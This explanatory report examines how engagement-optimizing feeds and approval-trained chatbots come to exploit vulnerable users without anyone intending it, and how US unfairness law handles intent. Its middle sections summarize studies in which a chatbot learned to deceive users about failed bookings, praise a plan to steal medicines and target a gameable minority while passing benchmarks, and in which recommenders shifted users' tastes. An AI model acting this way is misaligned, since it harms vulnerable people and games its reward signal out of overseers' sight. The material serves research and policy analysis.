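# Proving that an optimizer exploits human vulnerabilities when no one intended it

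## What does it mean to exploit a weakness without intending to?

Companies train social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots to raise a number they can measure, such as the minutes people spend watching, the adverts they click or how often they approve of an answer. In training, the system settles on whatever raises that number, which sometimes means exploiting a weakness in the person using it, such as a compulsive habit, a low mood or an inability to sleep. This creates a problem for courts and regulators in the United States and Europe, because many legal rules about taking advantage of people assume that someone meant to do it, and here there may be no such person.

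Suppose the operator of a short-video feed sets it to maximise watch time. Over some months, the system learns that certain users, who open the app after midnight and linger on videos about illness, break-ups or self-harm, stay longest when the next video is similar, so it shows them more of these videos. Many of these users are depressed, grieving or unable to sleep, and they end the night worse off than if they had watched an ordinary mix of videos. No engineer chose this, and the code contains no rule about midnight or grief.

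Young people describe something close to this hypothetical case. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 about screenshots from their own TikTok and Instagram feeds. One 19-year-old described opening Instagram in a low mood and hesitating over a couple of videos that matched it, "and then it just spirals". Others said they kept seeing material related to an old difficulty after their lives had moved on. Interviews can show how recommendations felt to the people who received them, but not what the software computed.

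### Some vocabulary

The feed in the example is an optimizer. Its behaviour comes from training or continual adjustment to raise a measured quantity, called its objective, rather than from rules someone wrote one by one. On short-video platforms, the objective is usually made up of engagement signals such as watch time and clicks, according to *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026). The recommender is the part of a platform that selects and orders what each user sees.

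A proxy is a recorded signal that stands in for something nobody recorded. Watch time is a proxy for satisfaction, and often a poor one. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this as a general fault of algorithms applied to human behaviour, which are often built to predict one thing in the hope of getting another. *SafeScreen* (2026), a proposal for screening videos before vulnerable people see them, accepts long viewing as a reasonable sign of satisfaction in general audiences but not in children, trauma survivors or people living with dementia.

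An optimizer's inputs can also serve as proxies. Use at three in the morning, for example, may indicate compulsion or insomnia. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a press release on a case under the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, names the time minors spend on the app at night as an important indicator of compulsive use. *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing* (Joinson, Haworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a related finding, based on the posting times and questionnaire scores of 310 members of a British cohort study. The signal is imprecise, since a nurse on a night shift also watches videos at three in the morning, but an optimizer can use any signal that improves its predictions of watch time on average.

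A vulnerability is a trait or state that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. It can last for years, as dementia does, or pass in a week, like a run of sleepless nights. Low mood is another passing state. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) found across four studies with 1,145 participants that people in a worse mood went on to browse more negative pages, and that people who browsed more negative pages felt worse afterwards. Experiments that manipulated first the pages and then the mood showed that each affects the other. The everyday associations were small (correlations of around 0.1). Participants chose their own pages, so this loop exists before any recommender acts on it. Sleeplessness may work in a similar way. *Perceived Impact of Social Media Use on Mental Health and Sleep-Related Outcomes* suggests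 that poor sleepers may use social media more at night and that this use may in turn worsen their sleep.

### Four features of manipulation

Most research on this kind of conduct uses the term "manipulation", which has many competing definitions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted those definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They treat these features as ways definitions differ, and do not require all four at once.

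A system has an incentive towards a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender that maximises engagement may have an incentive to steer people into a very long video series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. One way to look for incentives is to draw the training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's choices, through the user's state of mind, to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. It may still not learn to do so, because it has too little data or capacity, or because training led to a different solution.

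Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to the system, not to its designers. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They include intent to separate reliable patterns from flukes, because an optimizer that tries things at random will sometimes do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it. Researchers have proposed several technical definitions for measuring intent, some modelled on criminal law, but have not agreed on any of them.

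Covertness is how unaware a person is of the ways the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they accept it and coercion when they don't.

Harm is the feature that most depends on a comparison. On one account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. That depends on what would have happened instead. She might have seen the same videos in order of posting, a random selection, or a competitor's feed, or she might have put the phone down. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't settle whether she was harmed either, since people change anyway, often for the better.

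Carroll and colleagues want an account of manipulation that doesn't require designer intent, because AI systems can learn to manipulate without it. Language models imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Recommenders and chatbots learn from human feedback, and good feedback scores the same whether it was obtained honestly or by manipulation. A small numerical model of a feed can reproduce this effect. As some evidence that real recommenders learn such behavior, they note that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, though they grant that supply and demand may explain part of the pattern. A definition that requires designer intent would exclude all such behavior, however it affects users. They stress that dropping this requirement does not relieve designers of responsibility.

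Some recent definitions of manipulation still depend on intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a definition in which someone exerts influence "in order to achieve a goal". *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts of manipulation as trickery rely on the trickster's intentions, so they give no clear way to classify manipulation that emerges from automated behaviour.

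### A working definition of exploitation

For comparing laws, it helps to have a narrower notion than manipulation, and one that leaves minds out altogether. A system exploits a person if three links hold:

- Its behaviour depends on a vulnerability, or on a proxy for one (dependence).
- This raises the objective (gain).
- The person is worse off than under a stated baseline (harm).

No statute or court uses this definition. This report uses it as a standard for comparing laws, to show which links a claimant must prove under each law and what else that law requires.

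A system's behaviour depends on a vulnerability if it would change when the vulnerability or its proxy changed and everything else about the user stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues use intent to rule out one-off flukes. Dependence also rules them out, because a fluke does not vary systematically with anyone's grief. The baseline is the alternative treatment that harm is measured against, such as a feed that uses no personal data. It has to be stated because the choice of baseline can change whether the user counts as harmed. A lonely user might be worse off with the personalised feed than with a chronological one, yet better off than with no feed at all.

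The definition does not require exploitation to be hidden from the person, because that requirement might exclude people who understand what is happening to them. The young people Winstone and colleagues interviewed understood quite well how their feeds responded to them, but still described a persistent sense of limited control. One 18-year-old knew that his hostile comments brought him more of what he disliked.

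The three links distinguish exploitation from ordinary personalisation and accidental harm, which can look alike from the outside. A feed that shows more bread-baking videos to someone who enjoys baking is doing ordinary personalisation, because it relies on a taste rather than a vulnerability. If a widow is badly upset by a hospital drama clip that the feed is showing to everyone that evening, the clip may well have held her attention, but the harm is accidental because the feed would have shown it to her anyway. The midnight feed differs from both because it picks distressing videos *because of* signals that track distress, gains watch time by doing so, and leaves people worse off.

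Some cases in between are hard to classify. A feed that plays quiet piano music to people who can't sleep depends on a vulnerability and gains from it, yet may do them good. *SafeScreen* stresses that content that calms one person can disturb another with the same diagnosis, so neither content nor watch time alone can show whether a feed is exploiting someone. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, warns against treating a user who is looking for a way to recover as though they wanted more distress.

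A field experiment shows how hard it can be to establish all three links outside a thought experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use among users who got the boost rose by 14.75%, overall use rose by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content. The campaign gave these users a chance to respond to such content, and the system learned from their responses. Use clearly increased, although the platform had aimed for the opposite. But on this account the system learned that some users liked celebrity content, which is not a weakness, and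 a rise in late-night use does not by itself establish harm. The study is strong evidence that a feed can work against its operator's stated purpose, though it is much weaker evidence of exploitation.

### The ladder of mental states

If a law prohibited only what a company intends, the platform in that experiment would have nothing to answer for. But laws differ in the state of mind they require, and lawyers commonly rank the possibilities from the hardest to prove to the easiest. Applied to the midnight feed, they run as follows:

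- Intent (or purpose): the company runs the feed in order to keep distressed people watching.
- Knowledge: the company has some other aim, but knows that the feed does this and leaves it running.
- Recklessness: the company is aware of a serious risk that the feed does this, and goes ahead anyway.
- Negligence: the company may never have thought about it, but a reasonably careful company would have, and would have acted.
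- Strict liability: the company answers for the harm whatever it knew and however careful it was.

The midnight feed meets the working definition on every rung, but how much a claimant must prove about the company differs from rung to rung.

The law doesn't always separate intending a result from knowing it will happen. In American tort law, someone who knows that a result is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They also explain why some laws require proof of a particular state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a lower standard would frighten people out of saying useful and true things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to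 software, which has no liberty to protect, and that the law should hold the people who build and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. One might reply that a lower standard could still frighten off the company behind the software.

Negligence raises the problem of foreseeability, because a developer may plead that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of causes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous AI agents, argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility. The midnight feed suggests why. Hardly anyone could have guessed that lingering on break-up videos after midnight would become the trigger, but it is much easier to foresee that a system built to maximise watch time would find *some* trigger of this kind.

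The standard of proof in most civil cases in the United States and England requires the claimant to show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not. Americans call this the preponderance of the evidence, and the English call it the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many courts in continental Europe instead ask whether the judge is convinced. The civil standard doesn't require the claimant to rule out every innocent explanation, but it applies to each required element. Where a statute requires intent, even overwhelming evidence of harm does not make up for a lack of evidence that anyone intended it.

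### When there is no memo

Claimants usually prove a state of mind from what people wrote down or told each other, such as instructions, emails, or the minutes of a meeting. Federal deception claims in the United States, and most state ones, do not require intent to mislead. But the legal scholar Willis observes in *Deception by Design* that parties often introduce testimony and business records showing intent anyway, as powerful evidence that a practice was deceptive. Willis worries that machine learning can produce deceptive practices without leaving such records.

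Reading the code may help no more than reading the correspondence. xAI, which published the code for X's main feed, wrote in its 2026 documentation that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted sum of those predictions. Searching such code for a rule about lonely or sleepless people would probably turn up nothing, but that would prove very little, because the behaviour comes from what the model learned from users' histories.

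Some decisions do leave a trace. People chose the objective and the weights, and they may have run experiments, read complaints or received a warning from a colleague. This evidence bears more on knowledge, recklessness and negligence than on intent. If an analyst finds the midnight pattern and reports it to a manager, the company will find it much harder to deny knowledge from then on. If nobody runs the analysis, the files will contain no record of the pattern, which gives the company a reason not to look. Carroll and colleagues mention another reason, which is that a public demonstration of manipulation would damage the company whose system it concerned.

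## How does training produce exploitation that nobody asked for?

The midnight feed can result from ordinary trial and comparison. An optimizer varies what it shows people, records how the objective changes, and keeps the variations that raise it. A small example with invented numbers shows when this process will settle on exploitation.

### A feed with two kinds of user

Suppose 2% of a platform's users are vulnerable, and the objective is average daily watch time. Every user watches the ordinary feed for 30 minutes a day. With a harmful alternative full of distressing videos, the vulnerable users watch for 90 minutes and the other 98% watch for only 25.

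If the optimizer gives everyone the harmful feed, the average is

0.98 × 25 + 0.02 × 90 = 26.3 minutes.

This is less than 30, so the optimizer rejects the harmful feed. Now suppose it can choose a feed for each user, and gives the harmful one only to the vulnerable 2%:

0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 90 = 31.2 minutes.

The average has risen by 4%, so the optimizer keeps the change. The whole rise comes from the vulnerable users. Nothing has changed for anyone else, so a survey of typical users would probably find nothing wrong.

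Suppose the company then deletes the data field that marks users as vulnerable. The optimizer still has viewing times, searches and pauses, and from these it can pick out a group that includes 80% of the vulnerable users and 1% of the rest. The vulnerable users now average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 minutes, and the others average 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 30 = 29.95. Across the platform that gives

0.02 × 78 + 0.98 × 29.95 ≈ 30.9 minutes.

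Deleting the field removes only about a quarter of the gain. On a platform with 100,000 users, 1,600 vulnerable people would still get the harmful feed, along with 980 others whom the proxy misidentified as vulnerable. The platform would gain 96,000 minutes of viewing a day from the vulnerable users and lose 4,900 from the others, who watch less than before.

Even with a much worse proxy than this, the harmful feed would still raise the average. The feed adds 60 minutes for each vulnerable user who gets it and subtracts 5 for each other user, so it raises the average in any group where more than one person in 13 is vulnerable. In the whole population, one person in 50 is vulnerable. If a signal is a little over four times as common among vulnerable users as among everyone else, more than one in 13 of the users who show it will be vulnerable.

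In this example, exploitation increases total time on the platform because personalisation lets the optimizer show the harmful feed to a few users without driving away most of the others. If the harmful feed held most people for longer than the ordinary one, the optimizer would give it to everybody, and the harm would be general instead of targeted. The example assumes that the 90 minutes are harmful and does not show it. An optimizer that records only minutes would treat 90 minutes of soothing piano music the same way.

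### A chatbot trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an actual learning system would find and target such a minority. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests, and trained it to win approval from simulated users. A second language model read each conversation and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and adjusted the chatbot to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

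The simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking or gambling, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something risky such as smoking, or raised political questions. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The chatbot therapist called the plan clever and offered advice on avoiding notice.

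Real users would not all reward a therapist for this, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some of them "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others, who rewarded sound advice, as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising the other 98% appropriately. It also gave different answers to two users who differed only in these character traits, and this kind of comparison establishes that its behavior depends on the traits.

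Williams and colleagues also ran follow-up tests in which half the users were gameable but no notes called them gullible. In one version, the groups differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest. As with the deleted data field, an arbitrary proxy can replace an explicit label, and an imprecise proxy extends the harm to people outside the vulnerable group.

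The shorter account of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that whether a model learns to exploit a small minority of users depends more on the number of gameable conversations than on their share. A language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If this is right, a larger user base makes the problem worse, because 0.1% of 100 million users is still 100,000 people to learn from.

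### Why the obvious remedies failed

The researchers first tried mixing examples of harmless behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data.

They then had another language model screen out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of going, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour, even though the filter recognised most of the harmful replies and was rejecting nearly all the chatbot's conversations by the end of training. Among the borderline conversations that got through, slightly more harmful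 replies earned slightly higher ratings, and training extended that pattern to much more harmful ones. A company that removes the worst material from its training data may therefore still leave the chatbot with an incentive to harm users.

Standard tests also missed the problem. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding harmless examples to the training improved the scores but did not stop the behaviour in the therapy setting.

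When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely stated a harmful motive. Such reasoning would therefore usually not make up for the lack of a company memo showing intent to exploit users. It also may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its answer, as the researchers point out.

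### How far the findings carry

No real person took part in these experiments. The researchers concede that some of the settings are artificial, including a booking tool that never works, but they argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to give this kind of feedback. Their argument is a fair defence of the claim that such targeting *can* emerge, but it doesn't show how often it will. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared human and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic and more eager for a relationship with the chatbot from the start, and that their conversations developed differently.

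Some evidence comes from real feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot already in public use, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Models trained to predict approval picked up this bias among others, and the developers decided not to train the chatbot directly on these models' predictions. Real approval can evidently reward the wrong behaviour, although this finding doesn't involve vulnerable users in particular. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link but could have other explanations.

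The closest thing to a replication had mixed results. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of various sizes in three adapted versions of the same settings, with half the users gameable. They used a different training method, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say and so makes rare harmful replies less likely to become common. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (the correlation with size was −0.84), but more in the settings about risky choices and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

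To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-choices setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Larger models seemed to become more protective when their instructions gave them the role of therapist and explicitly described a user as vulnerable. They were also better at detecting and exploiting subtler cues, such as a message in which the user seemed to beg for validation. Deleting an explicit label could therefore increase exploitation, because it removes the warning but leaves the cue.

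Their results also show that this kind of training doesn't always lead to exploitation. Many of the larger models earned high ratings in the therapy setting with safe replies, and asking the user a question was one harmless way to score better. The difference seems to come from safety training rather than size, since two mid-sized models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But these users were simulated too, and a second language model's ratings of the same replies often disagreed with the first's.

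Two studies with other objectives point the same way, though neither tested whether models single anyone out. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for changing a simulated juror's mind. Against a stubborn juror, the number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six. The models often failed to recognise these claims as false, so not every invented claim was a lie. In the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did find targeting. In that study, 12 of 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to push an option, but the business had told the assistant which option to push.

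### Changing the user instead of the feed

The two-feed example treats the vulnerable 2% as fixed. But if a feed could make another 1% of users equally vulnerable, the average would rise by a further 0.6 minutes. An optimizer that can register such effects has an incentive to make people vulnerable as well as to find those who already are.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this incentive in a recommender whose objective is to predict clicks accurately. The recommender can get better at predicting its audience, or it can make the audience more predictable by changing people's interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

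A recommender that learns only from the next click can't connect today's article with next month's audience, so the incentive to change that audience stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues showed that engineers can expose this incentive by accident. In their simplest test, an algorithm had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number stopped the other from varying in the next round, which made it easy to predict. An ordinary learning algorithm guessed zero, as intended. The researchers then kept the objective the same and changed only the procedure for tuning the algorithm. They trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With enough copies, the algorithm often ended up guessing above 0.5, which made its current predictions less accurate but later ones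 easier.

They found a similar effect in a simulated news service. The added selection step made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. They proposed rotating the copies among separate audiences so that no copy benefited from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. A company does much the same kind of selection by hand when it runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the best figures, and it can do so without anyone there thinking about changing the users.

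Other recommenders plan ahead by design. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one that considered only the next choice. The simulated users' tastes changed in response to what they saw, and users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the other, and it strongly shifted users towards one of these more predictable tastes.

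Because engagement figures alone would make this look like a success, Carroll and colleagues also scored each recommender's selections by users' initial tastes. The long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, so the long-term recommender was showing people things they would not have valued at all when they started.

Because users' original tastes are a crude baseline, the researchers added a second one, natural preference shifts, which are the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random selections. The long-term recommender did badly on this measure too, scoring −1.09 against 2.01. When the researchers trained it to do well on both baselines as well as on engagement, its scores rose to 6.21 for the original tastes and 4.57 for the natural ones. Engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unrestricted version, which gives companies a reason not to adopt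 the remedy.

The harm link requires a stated baseline, and a random feed at least provides one. This baseline can mislead, because a good recommender might improve someone's tastes and still be penalized. The researchers also chose a simulation in which changing people's tastes would be rewarded, and they caution that this won't be true everywhere. A predictable user isn't necessarily vulnerable, though a compulsive viewer may well be both.

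### Scam advertisements at Meta

Evidence from a working commercial system is harder to find. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system selects advertisements to match each user's interests.

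This is close to the two-feed example. Clicking on a scam is an imprecise proxy for being easy to defraud, since some people click out of curiosity. The system only has to register that a person responds to advertisements of this type. It does not need to distinguish a scam from a genuine offer, or gullibility from interest. According to the documents, Meta's platforms carry 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which bring in about $7 billion a year.

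Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Meta had estimated internally that scams and other banned advertising would bring in about 10% of its revenue in 2024. Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate advertisements. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The article quotes no reply from him about personalisation.

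On this account, the system's behaviour depended on a sign of vulnerability, and Meta earned money from the advertisements. Harm is likely, since more exposure to fraud gives a susceptible person more chances to lose money, but the reporting doesn't compare these users' losses with what they would have lost under unpersonalised advertising. Nothing in it suggests that Meta built the system to seek out people who fall for scams, but the company's own documents had described the pattern, which is evidence that it knew. Meta's policy was also to ban suspicious advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and to charge likely scammers below that threshold more to advertise. Stone said the higher charges were meant to reduce scam advertising, and that in testing they lowered scam reports and slightly lowered advertising revenue.

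## Does American unfairness law need proof of intent?

The main federal law against unfair treatment of consumers does not require proof of intent. Whether a practice is unfair depends on its effect on people, and courts have held that the company's state of mind is irrelevant to that question. State of mind becomes relevant afterwards, if the government seeks fines or refunds or tries to hold an executive personally liable.

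The law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it, and private individuals cannot sue under it. Congress chose general wording because, as the FTC explained in a 1980 policy statement, legislators thought any list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. The general wording suits cases about optimizers, which may find practices that no legislator has thought of.

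### The three-part test

The 1980 statement set out three tests for unfairness, and in 1994 Congress wrote them into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money, but the FTC also counts unwarranted risks to health and safety. Its example was a company that gave out free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. A small harm to many people is enough, and so is a significant risk of concrete harm, but trivial or speculative harm is not.

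Vulnerability is relevant to the second condition. The FTC normally expects people to protect themselves by choosing among products, and it steps in when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice. One such obstacle is undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as promoting a fraudulent cure to seriously ill cancer patients. In a 1975 case of this kind, the patients' susceptibility was one reason the FTC banned the advertisements instead of requiring fuller disclosure. But the agency conceded that undue influence is difficult to define, and said it would act only against practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury.

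Under the third condition, the FTC weighs a practice's harms against its benefits. It also considers the downsides of a remedy, including extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

This test requires harm, but not the other two links in the working definition of exploitation, gain and dependence. The FTC does not have to prove gain, because a practice can be unfair even if it loses money. It does not have to prove dependence either, because a feed that injured all its users equally could also be unfair. Proof of dependence would still help with the second condition. The operator of the midnight feed would argue that anyone can close the app. The FTC could answer with evidence that the feed responds to signs of sleeplessness or compulsive use by showing people whatever makes it hardest for them to stop.

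### What courts have held about intent and causation

The leading case on intent is *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988). Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin, a pest control company, sold termite guarantees that customers could renew for the lifetime of a building at a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it began raising those fees by at least 40% and sent notices to about 207,000 customers. When the FTC found this unfair, Orkin replied that it had relied in good faith on its lawyers' advice. Judge Clark assumed this was true but held that it made no difference, because the unfairness standard "does not take into account the mental state of the party accused".

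The evidence of injury was simple. The contracts fixed the fee and did not warn customers of any increase, yet the increases had brought in more than $7 million over four years. There was no evidence that a competitor would offer customers the same terms. Orkin reversed the increase for some people, but only if they complained. In a memo in the record, Orkin's president weighed about $2.3 million of extra income against the risk of lawsuits and complaints. Claimants hope to find documents like this, but the finding of unfairness did not depend on it.

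Orkin, however, knew what it was doing to its customers and was at most mistaken about whether it was legal. *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc.* is closer to the case of a platform that has never examined what its feed does to grieving people. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create and send cheques drawn on any bank account whose details they could supply. For years Qchex did not verify that the account belonged to the user, and fraudsters used the site heavily.

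McKeown (2010), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc*, rejected Qchex's argument that its users had created the cheques because nothing could happen without their input. By that logic, she wrote, a publishing house does not create books, because an author supplies the content. She also held that the FTC does not have to prove actual knowledge of the harm. A business can be liable for contributing to other people's fraud if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of what it did.

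The injury was very predictable. Qchex had received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the start. Nobody could say exactly how many cheques were fraudulent, but Qchex's database showed that accounts it later froze for fraud had produced cheques worth more than $402 million, over half the total value. The court accepted this as proof of substantial injury. A case about a feed might likewise rest on figures for a whole group of users, without establishing what happened to each one.

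*Neovi* would weaken two defences. A platform could not easily argue that users caused their own injuries because their clicks had steered the feed. Nor could it easily argue that a competitor's feed would have harmed them just as much, since McKeown held that it is no defence that someone else would have injured the same consumers. This restricts the choice of baseline. But fraudsters steered Qchex, and the victims were mostly other people. On the midnight feed, the injured users do the clicking themselves, so the platform would probably raise the first argument again under the second condition and say that they could have stopped.

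Orkin and Qchex also asked the courts in their cases to follow rulings under similar state laws, and both courts refused. Recent verdicts against social media companies under state unfair-practices laws therefore do not settle what Section 5 means.

### Children's purchases on Amazon

In a 2016 case against Amazon over in-app charges, the FTC did not have to prove that the design exploited a vulnerability. According to the FTC, many children's apps in Amazon's store prompted players to use imaginary currency, such as a "boatload of doughnuts", and Amazon charged the account holder real money. Young children may not understand the difference, so the charges plausibly depended on a vulnerability. But the legal issue was whether parents had given express informed consent and could reasonably have avoided the charges.

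Judge John Coughenour ruled for the FTC without a trial. He found that a reasonable customer would not know that a "free" app could run up charges, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children*. Carrier Management (2016) quotes the evidence he cited of substantial injury: the millions of dollars billed without a mechanism for consent, the thousands of complaints and the time people had spent seeking refunds. Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016) reports that he refused the FTC's request for an injunction against future violations. The case ended about a year later with refunds of up to $70 million, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

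Tushnet (2016), in *FTC rules don't explain excessive redactions in FTC v. Amazon*, criticised the judge for redacting from the ruling embarrassing and highly relevant information about Amazon's business practices that did not appear to include any trade secrets. Even when a case uncovers how a company makes its decisions, researchers and other regulators may not get to see that information.

### When knowledge does matter

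A company that violates Section 5 for the first time does not normally face a fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the company has broken a specific FTC rule, or one of several statutes that are enforced the same way. It must prove that the company actually knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply this knowledge. The FTC can also seek penalties if it has already condemned a practice in an order against another company, but only if the defendant actually knew the practice was unlawful.

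A company's knowledge has also become more important when the FTC seeks refunds for consumers. McKeown upheld an order under Section 13(b) for Neovi to give up $535,358 in revenue. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not authorise the FTC to obtain money for consumers. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the agency accepted that ruling and again asked Congress to restore the power. For an ordinary Section 5 violation, the FTC's main remaining route to refunds is to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. This standard is objective, but it would be hard to meet if nobody at the company had noticed the pattern.

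Individuals have more protection than companies. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld rulings against Corpay, a seller of business fuel cards that had charged customers fees they did not know about. To hold its chief executive liable as well, the FTC had to show that he had "some knowledge" of the practices and either took part in them or had authority to control them. Other appeals courts count reckless indifference as knowledge, as well as deliberately avoiding the truth while knowing that deception is highly probable. The chief executive was liable on four of five counts. The fifth concerned cards falsely advertised as limited to fuel. Courthouse News reports that the court found no mention of those advertisements in any of his communications cited by the FTC. An executive who suspected the midnight pattern and told staff not to investigate might be liable under this standard,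 but one who never thought about it probably would not be, even if the company was.

### Internal tests as evidence

Two large settlements show how useful a company's own experiments can be as evidence. In December 2022, Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over players' accidental purchases. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout let players buy items with a single press, that Epic ignored more than a million complaints, and that it used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find.

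In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion in civil penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds) over its Prime subscription service. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. According to the agency, executives had slowed or rejected changes that would have reduced unwanted enrolments, because the changes would have hurt revenue. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing. The case also relied on a federal statute about online subscriptions, which allowed the FTC to seek penalties.

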